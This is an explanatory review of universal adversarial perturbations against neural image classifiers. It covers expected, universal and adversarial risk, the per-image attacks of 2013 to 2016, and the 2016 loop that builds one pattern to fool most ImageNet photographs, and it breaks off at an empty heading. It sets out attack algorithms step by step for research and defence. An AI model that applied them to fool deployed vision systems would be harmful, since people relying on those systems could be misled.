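# Why standard training leaves image classifiers open to universal perturbations, and what earlier studies measured

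## Standard training, universal perturbations and the risk that training leaves uncontrolled

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". For more than a decade, the leading classifiers have been neural networks, which compute their output through many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A universal perturbation is a single small pattern of changes to pixel values that makes such a network misclassify most pictures it is added to. Its designer doesn't need to know those pictures in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations* and found such patterns for all six networks they examined, some of them among the best classifiers of the day.

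Those networks were trained on unaltered photographs, as most classifiers are. This method works very well by the measure it optimizes, which is average performance on clean images, but that measure doesn't include images that somebody has altered.

### Learning from clean images

Training starts from images that people have labelled. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every possible label, and a loss function turns these probabilities into one penalty. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss has no upper limit, because the probability on the correct label can be arbitrarily close to zero.

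The training algorithm takes a small batch of images, computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the average loss on that batch, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch. After many thousands of such steps the average loss over the training images is small. Statisticians call that average the empirical risk, and the whole procedure empirical risk minimisation, or standard training for short. With $\theta$ for the weights, $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ training images, $y_i$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss, the aim is

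$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

People who use a classifier care about its expected risk, which is the average loss over the whole population of images from which the training set is a sample. Nobody can compute this exactly, but the average loss on a test set not used in training gives a fair estimate. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) credit empirical risk minimisation with great success at finding classifiers of low expected risk, but add that these classifiers often fail on deliberately altered inputs. Both can be true because, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, a model with low expected risk may still do arbitrarily badly on any single input.

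### What a budget of 10 out of 255 allows

A colour image stores three whole numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation is an array of the same shape that an attacker adds to the image. The perturbation budget limits its size. Under the most common rule, a budget of 10 means that each number can change by at most 10 in either direction, about 4% of the scale, so a value of 128 stays between 118 and 138. Some papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 10/255. The attacker can change every number by the full budget at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers.

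Some authors instead cap the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used both rules, capping the largest change at 10 and the Euclidean length at 2,000. In their data, the largest value in an image averaged about 250 and the Euclidean length of an image about 50,000, so each cap was roughly 4% of the corresponding average. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 2,000 corresponds to a typical change of about five steps per number, which people can barely see.

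Without a cap on the perturbation, an attacker could paint a truck over a cat, and "truck" would then be the right answer. The appropriate cap depends on the images, and an error rate means little unless the cap is given with it. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives 10/255 as a popular choice for universal perturbations. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) used 10/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits in stark black and white, it allowed 76.5/255. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) used the same caps on CIFAR-10 and MNIST to study changes made separately for each image. Caps of this order are still in use. *LAMP* (2026), which attacks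 models that answer questions about several images together, sets 12/255.

### One change per image, or one for all

A per-image perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes separately for each image. In *Group-Structured Adversarial Training*, Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) write both per-image and universal attacks as maximisation problems. A per-image attack solves a separate problem for each image, whereas a universal attack solves one problem to find a single change that maximises the average loss over all the images.

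The universal attacker therefore has the harder task but needs less at the moment of attack. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the network's design and weights and has sample images of the same general kind as the future ones, but does not know the future images themselves. Outside a computer, such an attack could take the form of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, the paper's example, which alters every frame in the same way. Because the task is harder, universal attacks have used larger perturbations. On ImageNet, according to Shafahi and colleagues, per-image perturbations of size 2 are often enough to degrade a conventionally trained network considerably, while earlier work on universal perturbations had used 10.

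### Three risks and their order

Let $S$ be the set of changes the budget allows, $v$ one such change, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the population of images and labels. Three quantities describe how well a network with weights $\theta$ performs.

1. Expected risk, the average loss on clean images:

$$R_{\text{exp}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

2. Universal risk, the average loss under the worst single change shared by all images:

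$$R_{\text{uni}}(\theta) = \max_{v \in S}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x + v, y)\big]$$

3. Adversarial risk, the average loss when each image suffers its own worst change:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v \in S}\ L(\theta, x + v, y)\Big]$$

The formulas for universal and adversarial risk contain the same symbols in a different order. For universal risk, the attacker picks one $v$ and the loss is then averaged over all images, while for adversarial risk the attacker picks a new $v$ for each image before the average is taken. An attacker limited to one perturbation will fool fewer images than one who can choose a new perturbation each time. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, describe the per-image problem as the "expectation of maximum loss" and note that it can be split into separate, simpler problems, one per image, whereas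 the universal problem cannot.

Suppose now that $S$ contains the zero perturbation, the change that leaves every pixel alone. Any ordinary budget satisfies this condition. Then for every network and every loss function

$$R_{\text{exp}}(\theta)\ \le\ R_{\text{uni}}(\theta)\ \le\ R_{\text{adv}}(\theta).$$

The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of the universal risk, which is the largest value that the average loss reaches as $v$ ranges over $S$. Since $S$ includes $v = 0$, where the average loss equals the expected risk, the universal risk cannot be smaller than the expected risk.

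For the right-hand inequality, fix any change $v$ in $S$. On each image, the loss under $v$ is at most the loss under the worst change for that image, because $v$ is itself one of the changes among which the worst is sought:

$$L(\theta, x + v, y)\ \le\ \max_{v' \in S}\ L(\theta, x + v', y).$$

Averaging both sides preserves the inequality and turns the right-hand side into the adversarial risk, so the average loss under $v$ is at most $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$. This holds for any choice of $v$, including the one that makes the average loss largest, which completes the proof. Mummadi and colleagues set out the chain of inequalities in 2018 and proved its second half by contradiction from the same observation.

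Universal and adversarial risk are equal if one pattern is the worst change for every image. Usually they differ, and Xu and Singh define a series of quantities between them. Each quantity uses the worst change for each image separately, but considers only changes that fool at least $k$ images. If the worst universal perturbation fools $\kappa$ images, then every $k$ from $\kappa$ down to 1 gives an upper bound on the universal risk, and the bounds grow looser as $k$ falls.

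### Pushing on the wrong end

Standard training lowers the expected risk, which is a lower bound on the universal risk, but this does not guarantee that the universal risk falls. Suppose that better training cuts a network's clean error from 10% to 2%. The bound then implies that its error under the worst universal perturbation is at least 2%, where before it was at least 10%. The actual error might be 2% or close to 100%.

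Adversarial training perturbs the training images as training proceeds, choosing perturbations that make the network err, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. If it brings the adversarial error down to 5%, the error under any universal perturbation within the same budget is at most 5%. Mądry and colleagues stress that a small adversarial risk rules out every attack the budget allows, including attacks not yet invented.

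In practice the guarantee is weaker than that, because nobody can find the exact worst change for a network of realistic size. Training and testing both rely on a search, and Uesato and colleagues point out that any search gives only a lower bound on the true adversarial risk. They showed how large the error can be by attacking published defences with a stronger search. At a budget of 8, one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 75% accuracy in the original kind of test to below 10%. At a budget of 2, an ImageNet defence fell from 75% to zero. Adversarial training therefore provides its upper bound only to the extent that its search comes close to the true worst case.

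### Two classifiers with the same clean error

An invented example shows how much room the chain leaves. Suppose a program must sort 100 photographs, 50 taken by day and 50 by night, using two measurements of each. Brightness is +20 by day and −20 by night, and tint is +3 by day and −3 by night. Both measurements have the wrong sign in two of the photographs, a day scene under a thunderstorm and a floodlit night scene.

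The brightness classifier divides brightness by 20 and outputs "day" if the result is above zero. The tint classifier does the same with tint divided by 3. Both give the same score on every clean photograph, either +1 or −1, and both are wrong only on the two exceptions. Any loss that depends only on the score and the correct label has the same average for both, so empirical risk gives no reason to prefer either.

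Here, a perturbation can move each measurement by at most 5. Each error counts as a loss of 1, so the three risks are error rates.

| | Expected risk | Universal risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness classifier | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Tint classifier | 2% | 50% | 100% |

No permitted shift is large enough to move a brightness of 20 across zero, so the brightness classifier's answers don't change. Lowering every tint by 5 turns +3 into −2, so the tint classifier labels all 100 photographs "night" and gets half of them wrong. An attacker who can alter each photograph separately can make every answer wrong by lowering the tint of the day scenes and raising that of the night scenes. A pattern that drives all images to one label causes an error rate of only 50% when there are two equally common labels, but it would cause 99.9% with 1,000 equally common labels.

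Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained real networks on data with a similar structure. Each example consisted of 50 measurements. One measurement separated the two classes perfectly with a single cut, while each of the other 49 needed four cuts to do so. A classifier that averages over all 50 is always right, and an attacker has to disturb a large share of the measurements to overturn it. Networks trained the standard way also classified the clean data perfectly, but they depended on the one-cut measurement alone. Small universal perturbations, 99.6% concentrated on that measurement, wrecked their performance. The result was similar for images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck, where the perturbation was almost entirely in the digit. Shah and colleagues designed these data sets so that one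 easy feature would be enough, and they conjecture that the findings extend to ordinary photographs.

The inequality permits this weakness but does not prove that standard training produces it, because the inequality holds for the brightness classifier as well as the tint classifier. Ordinary gradient descent on the day and night photographs, starting with zero weight on both raw measurements, would produce a resistant classifier. Each weight grows in proportion to the size of its measurement, so brightness would get far more weight than tint. Shah and colleagues recall earlier proofs that, for linear networks and classes that a flat boundary can separate, training converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which is a robust one. Proofs from 2022 onward show that gradient training can also select a weak network, but whether it does so on real photographs has to be tested.

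### Three ways of keeping score

Studies report the evidence using three measures. The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Accuracy under universal perturbation is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when the perturbation is added. Universal robustness, as Mummadi and colleagues define it, is the smallest budget at which some universal perturbation causes a chosen error rate, which they set at 75% in their tests of image classifiers.

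In the day and night example, lowering every tint by 5 gives the tint classifier a fooling ratio of 50% and cuts its accuracy from 98% to 50%. Fifty labels change, 49 from right to wrong and one, the floodlit night scene's, from wrong to right. Because the fooling ratio counts both kinds of change, Shafahi and colleagues preferred accuracy. They described the fooling ratio as an uncommon metric, but a 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues found it the most widely adopted. At a stated error rate of 50%, universal robustness is 3 for the tint classifier and 20 for the brightness classifier.

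The fooling ratio alone does not determine a network's accuracy under a perturbation. If a network classifies 70% of clean images correctly and a pattern has a fooling ratio of 80%, the remaining accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on which labels changed and to what. All three scores also depend on the search that produced the pattern. A poor search misses the most damaging patterns and makes the network look stronger than it is, because the measured fooling ratio is too low, the accuracy is too high or the smallest budget is too large.

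## 2013 to 2016: attacks on single images and the first sign of shared directions

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace deliberate attacks on classifiers to 2004, when researchers got messages past linear spam filters by altering the text. An attacker then might change every character of an e-mail. The work on images that began in 2013 drew attention because the changes were so small. Until late 2016, it dealt almost entirely with perturbations made for one image at a time.

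### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. Take an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $t$. In essence, they minimised

$$c\,\|r\|_2^2 + L(\theta,\, x + r,\, t)$$

over the change $r$, while keeping every value of $x + r$ between 0 and 1. The first term penalises large changes. The second is small when the network gives the wrong label a high probability, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. The attack repeats the minimisation with different values of $c$ and keeps the smallest change that works. Its usual name, L-BFGS, is that of the general-purpose minimisation algorithm that does the work.

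On MNIST, this search reduced the accuracy of conventionally trained networks to 0%. The average change was about 0.06 per pixel, or 15 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times larger, still left 51% of the digits correctly classified. On AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065, less than two steps out of 255.

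Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on different images. They did not test whether the change computed for one image would also fool a network when added to a different image, as a universal perturbation must.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) tentatively suggested that misclassified images lie in tiny pockets scattered through image space, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. A random sample would almost never land in a pocket, yet every ordinary image would have one nearby. If so, there would be no particular reason to expect a shift that moves one image into a pocket to do the same to a second image.

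### One step along the gradient

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single calculation. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list of slopes that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. One backward pass through the network yields all the slopes. The attack then moves every value by the full budget $\varepsilon$, upward where the slope is positive and downward where it is negative:

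$$v = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

If the loss were exactly linear in the pixel values, no other change within the budget could raise it more.

The simplest model they attacked on MNIST was a softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per digit and turns the scores into probabilities. At a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, it got 99.9% of the test digits wrong. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is about 64 steps out of 255, which is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, the error was 87.15% at a budget of 0.1. Those images had been rescaled in a way that changed the spread of their values, so the figure isn't comparable with a budget of 8/255 on raw pixels.

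Goodfellow and colleagues showed an ImageNet example on the network GoogLeNet but gave no error rate. A later survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), reports an error rate of about 63 to 69% under the one-step attack for budgets from 2 to 32 out of 255. Increasing the budget sixteenfold therefore changed the error rate little, presumably because the slopes of the loss at the original image poorly predict the loss farther away.

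Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that a deep network with enough units can represent a function that resists small changes to its input, but that the usual training objective does not require it to learn one. When they added one-step adversarial examples to the training of a maxout network, its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Many small changes that add up

Their explanation of the weakness was the opposite of the pockets. Networks fail, they argued, because they behave too much like linear functions of their input. Consider a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, the gap between the two scores. A perturbation $v$ changes the gap by $w \cdot v$. Within a budget of $\varepsilon$ per value, the largest possible change comes from giving each $v_i$ the same sign as $w_i$:

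$$\max_{|v_i| \le \varepsilon}\ w \cdot v \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ the average size of a weight. The budget stays the same however large the image is, but the effect on the gap grows with $n$.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose that the weights of "cat" and "truck" differ by 0.01 on each value, sometimes in favour of one class and sometimes of the other, and that an attack can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314. Each change can then shift the gap between the two classes' scores by at most 0.000314. If every shift favours the same class, the total is 3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total averages zero with a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017.

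A perturbation with aligned signs would change the label of an image with a clean gap of 0.5 at a budget of just over 4/255. A random pattern one standard deviation in the harmful direction would need a budget of about 230/255.

However, the clean gap is itself a sum over 3,072 values, and with weights of this size it could exceed 10, in which case a shift of 0.96 would not change the prediction. High dimension is dangerous only if the contributions for and against a class largely cancel on clean images, so that the gap stays small while the sum of the absolute weights grows. This can happen on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under the one-step attack with a budget of 0.25. For this model, the one-step attack is exactly the worst case within a given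 budget.

In a linear classifier the slopes are the weights, which are the same for every image, so the attack on logistic regression used only two patterns, one for all the 3s and its negative for all the 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues expected something similar of deep networks. They concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters most, rather than the exact point in space, and that perturbations therefore carry over from one clean image to another. This was the first hint in the literature on deep networks that one pattern might work on many images.

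"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supported the remark only with indirect experiments. Moving one handwritten 4 over a range of distances along the gradient-sign direction produced wrong labels in long unbroken stretches, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. On images that a maxout network had misclassified, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time when it was also wrong. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks helped little, and the group still misclassified 91.1% of the attacked digits. These results suggest that different networks share harmful directions. For the claim that different images share them in a deep network, the paper relied on an analogy with linear models.

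### The ceiling on a fixed shift

Using one pattern for every image also makes an attack on a linear classifier less effective. A fixed $v$ moves every score gap by the same amount, so a pattern that pushes the 3s towards the 7s also pushes the 7s farther from the decision boundary. As with the tint classifier in the day and night example, the pattern causes errors in only one of the two classes. At the budget where logistic regression reached 99% error under the per-image attack, adding either of that attack's two patterns to every digit would have produced an error rate of about 50%.

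More classes leave more room. Let a linear classifier compute a score $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ for each of $K$ classes and choose the highest. Adding $v$ to an image raises the score of class $k$ by $w_k \cdot v$, a number that doesn't depend on the image. Call the class that gains most $j$. An image that already had $j$ on top will keep it there, because no rival has gained more. Class $j$ therefore loses none of its images. If the $K$ classes are equally common and the classifier is perfect on clean data, the error under a fixed pattern is at most

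$$1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

The pattern $v$ reaches this ceiling, which is 90% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, when it sends every image to label $j$. To do that, it has to raise the score of $j$ above every other score. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that one perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class, so a linear classifier with many classes may stay well below its ceiling at a small budget. This ceiling does not apply to deep networks, because the same $v$ can raise different scores on different images. In principle, it could make a network label every cat a truck and every truck a cat.

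### A step to the nearest boundary

The one-step attack is quick, but it spends the whole budget on every image whether or not the image needs it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to measure how far each image lies from the decision boundary. For a two-class linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ the boundary is flat, and the shortest way across runs at right angles to it:

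$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

With the 3,072 weights of 0.01 from the worked example, $\|w\|_2$ is 0.554. An image with a gap of 0.5 is therefore 0.90 from the decision boundary. Moving it to the boundary changes each value by 0.016, the same 4 steps out of 255 as before.

For a network with many classes, DeepFool treats the scores as linear around the current image. It estimates the distance to each rival class's boundary by dividing the score gap by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients. It moves the image to the nearest boundary, recomputes everything at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. Fewer than three rounds were usually enough. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation that changes the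 label, so its distances can be too large but never too small.

DeepFool compared its attack with the two older attacks on six networks trained on clean data. The table gives the average perturbation length as a percentage of the image's Euclidean length.

| Network and data | Clean error | DeepFool | L-BFGS search | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 20% | 25% | 100% |
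| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 11% | 12% | 39% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 13% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.27% | no figure | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.19% | no figure | 4.7% |

The last column somewhat overstates DeepFool's advantage because the one-step attack used the smallest single budget that made 90% of the images fail, and most of those images fail at a smaller one. The comparison with the L-BFGS search is fairer, and those distances are close. DeepFool was much faster, taking 0.11 seconds per image on the first network, compared with more than four for the search. That speed made attacks on ImageNet practical, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same step as the inner loop of the first universal attack in 2016.

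### Any label, on every image

By 2016 there was little doubt that an attacker could make a standard network misclassify an image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) took on the harder task of producing a particular wrong label each time. They kept the form of the 2013 search, with one term for the size of the change and one for the attack's success, but tried seven formulas for the second term. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, performed worst. Among the best was the gap between the target label's raw score and the highest raw score of any other label, counted only until the target is ahead. They also rounded the results to whole pixel values, which earlier authors had mostly not done and which can undo a very small change.

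Their networks were 99.5% accurate on MNIST and 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they used Inception v3, which places the right label among its top five guesses 96% of the time. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset and succeeded on all of them, under each of three measures of the size of the change. With randomly chosen target labels, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.16 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet, or about 41, 3.3 and 1.5 steps out of 255. When any wrong label counted as a success, ImageNet photographs needed a change of about one step.

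In some cases Carlini and Wagner could obtain the label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, but the label to which Inception v3 gave the lowest probability required a change of 2.6 steps on average. The one-step attack produced a randomly chosen target label on ImageNet only 2% of the time. It easily moves an image out of its correct class but has little control over which class the image ends up in.

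The same paper tests the linear explanation on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. It measures the target's raw score along a straight line from each original image to its altered version. The score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. In the same year, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted".

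Later evidence weakened the linear explanation. Networks of this type are exactly linear only within small regions of image space, and the slopes change from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the lines from images to their altered versions and found that they crossed many regions, more in gradient-sign directions than in random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The finding rules out the strict version, in which one set of slopes holds all the way to the altered image. But a score can still rise fairly steadily across many regions, as Carlini and Wagner's did, and that is enough for small effects to add up. The finding is a bigger problem for explaining universal perturbations, because if the slopes change even on the short way from an image to its altered copy, there is little reason to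 assume that they agree between two unrelated photographs.

### Why random noise does so little

In the worked example, aligned signs moved the gap 55 times as far as one standard deviation of random signs, and 55 is the square root of 3,072. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general form of this relation. Let $r^*$ be the smallest change of any kind that alters an image's label. Now restrict the attacker to a randomly chosen subspace with $m$ of the $d$ dimensions of image space, and let $r_S$ be the smallest change available there. With high probability,

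$$\|r_S\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2.$$

For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary along a subspace is the score gap divided by the length of the part of $w$ that lies in the subspace. For a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, that part has about $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and so about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the worst-case distance. Random noise is the case $m = 1$, where the factor becomes $\sqrt{d}$, or about 400 on ImageNet. The 2013 experiment on MNIST fits roughly. MNIST images have 784 pixels, which gives a factor of 28, and noise 16 times the size of the worst-case change fooled the classifier on about half of the digits.

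The proof covers curved boundaries only if the radius of curvature of the boundary between two classes is much larger than the image's distance from it. This condition becomes stricter as $m$ shrinks, and for pure noise on ImageNet the radius would have to be at least 750,000 times the distance. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure curvature in so many dimensions, so they looked at two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary was nearly straight except where three classes met.

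They also tested the formula on LeNet and two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. For subspaces ranging from the full space down to 1% of its dimensions, the measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. The formula therefore holds well for attackers limited to 1% of the dimensions, who need a change only ten times the minimum. For a single random direction, they offer only the theorem and one illustrated photograph.

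If the boundaries near different photographs faced in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would work little better than noise on most of them. The scaling law implies that on ImageNet it would then need to be hundreds of times larger than a change made for a single image. A universal perturbation that worked at a much smaller size would suggest that the boundaries share directions.

### From one image to all of them

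The attacks from 2013 to 2016 computed a separate perturbation for each image, so their error rates estimate adversarial risk, which is only an upper bound on universal risk. When an attack succeeds on every image, that bound is 100% and gives no information about universal risk. A lower rate, such as the 87.15% on CIFAR-10, is not a firm bound either, because a better search might have fooled more images. Mummadi and colleagues nevertheless cited Goodfellow's paper, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner in 2018 for the claim that standard training also gives little robustness against universal perturbations.

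In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether a change computed for one photograph also fools CaffeNet when added to others. They used changes from both DeepFool and the one-step attack. At equal length, these changes fooled the network on far fewer photographs than a pattern built from many images.

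## 2016 to 2017: one pattern that changes most ImageNet predictions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one pattern for each network from 10,000 photographs, correcting it each time it failed on one of them. The patterns shifted each pixel value by at most 10 steps, yet they changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on the network. They published the work in 2017 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and released their code and ready-made patterns.

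### Building the pattern

Let $\hat{k}(x)$ be the label that the network gives to image $x$. The pattern $v$ has to satisfy two constraints:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_x\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The first constraint limits the pattern's size to $\xi$, measured either by the largest change to any pixel value or by Euclidean length. The second sets a minimum fooling ratio. With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the network's predicted label must change for at least 80% of images. Since this constraint compares the network's predictions with and without the pattern, the attacker needs sample images but not their correct labels.

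The search runs as a loop over the sample images.

1. Start with a pattern of zeros.
2. Add the current pattern to the next image. If the network's label already differs from its label for the clean image, go on to the following image.
3. If the label hasn't changed, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra push $\Delta v$ that takes this image, with the pattern already on it, across the decision boundary. Add that push to the pattern.
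4. If the new pattern exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest pattern that doesn't.
5. After each full pass, count how many of the sample images change label. Stop if the share is above the target, and otherwise make another pass.

Steps 3 and 4 together give the update

$$v \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{p,\xi}(v + \Delta v),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{p,\xi}$ stands for the return to the budget. Under the pixel cap this means clipping, so a change of 13 becomes 10 and a change of −4 stays as it is. Under the Euclidean cap the whole pattern shrinks by one factor. A pattern of length 2,500 would shrink to 80% of its size to meet a cap of 2,000.

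Either operation can undo part of the push, so the image that prompted it may keep its original label. A push for one image can also stop the pattern from working on an earlier one. The method therefore needs several passes, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that the loop is not guaranteed to reach its target.

The tint classifier from the day and night example shows how the loop can get stuck. A day scene has a tint of +3, so the first push is slightly more than 3 downward. Adding that pattern to a night scene moves its tint from −3 to about −6, and it is still labelled "night". Changing its label takes an upward push of slightly more than 6, which turns the pattern into about +3 and restores the correct label on every day scene. The next day scene reverses the pattern again, so the fooling ratio stays at 50% and the loop never ends if the target is higher. With 1,000 classes, each image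 has many possible wrong labels, and the pushes for different images need not conflict so directly.

The method is slow because each pass may run DeepFool thousands of times. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that computing a single pattern takes several hours on one graphics processor.

### Results on 50,000 new photographs

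Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked six networks that other groups had trained on clean ImageNet photographs. CaffeNet (a near copy of AlexNet) and VGG-F have eight layers each, while VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 are deeper. For each network, they computed two patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class. One pattern could change each pixel value by at most 10, and the other could have a Euclidean norm of at most 2,000. They then added each pattern to all 50,000 validation images. The table gives the fooling ratios.

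| Network | Pixel cap, sample images | Pixel cap, new images | Euclidean cap, sample images | Euclidean cap, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

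The ratio fell by at most 2.4 percentage points between the 10,000 images used to fit each pattern and new images, and in three of the twelve comparisons it rose slightly. Half of the differences are no larger than the 0.4 points or so that chance alone produces in a sample of 10,000. A pattern of this size has about 150,000 adjustable numbers, so the loop could have fitted them to quirks of the 10,000 images, but then the ratio would have collapsed on new ones. The patterns therefore rely on something general in how these networks respond to photographs. They also worked on pictures that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took with a mobile phone.

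The eight-layer networks were fooled more often under the pixel cap, and the four deeper ones under the Euclidean cap. The result for the deeper networks is odd because the pixel cap allows longer patterns. A pattern that changes every value by the full 10 steps has a Euclidean length of about 3,900, almost twice the Euclidean cap. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, reran the attack under the pixel cap and found that the patterns for GoogLeNet had an average length of about 2,400. Yet in the original experiment, a pattern of length 2,000 fooled GoogLeNet more often than the one made under the pixel cap.

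DeepFool's search is a likely reason for the ratios near 78%. It looks for perturbations of small Euclidean length, which change some pixel values much more than others, and clipping at 10 reduces the largest changes. If this explanation is right, the ratios reflect a weakness of the attack more than any strength of the networks.

Later attacks fooled these networks more often, so the 2016 figures are lower bounds on how often a universal perturbation of that size can fool them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, used the same design, with 10,000 sample images, a pixel cap of 10 and the same 50,000 test images. Their attack fooled VGG-16 on 98.4% of the images, compared with 78.3% for the original method. The average over five networks rose from 82.5% to 95.9%.

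### Other patterns of the same length

To find out whether the loop was necessary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the pattern it produced for CaffeNet with the two changes made for a single photograph, random noise, the sum of the separate changes for all the sample images, and the average ImageNet image. They scaled each to a range of Euclidean lengths. At a length of 2,000, the universal pattern changed 85% of the labels and random noise changed 10%. On their conference poster, they reported 45% for the best alternative.

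Adding up perturbations computed separately for every image is much less effective than using the universal pattern, even though both draw on the same number of images. The loop that builds the universal pattern computes each perturbation with the previous ones already added, and it skips images that the pattern already fools.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the scaling law for random directions to estimate that noise would need a length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet photograph. Their pattern changed the label of most photographs at a tenth of that length, which is strong evidence that the decision boundaries near different photographs share directions. They then examined those directions.

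### How few photographs are enough

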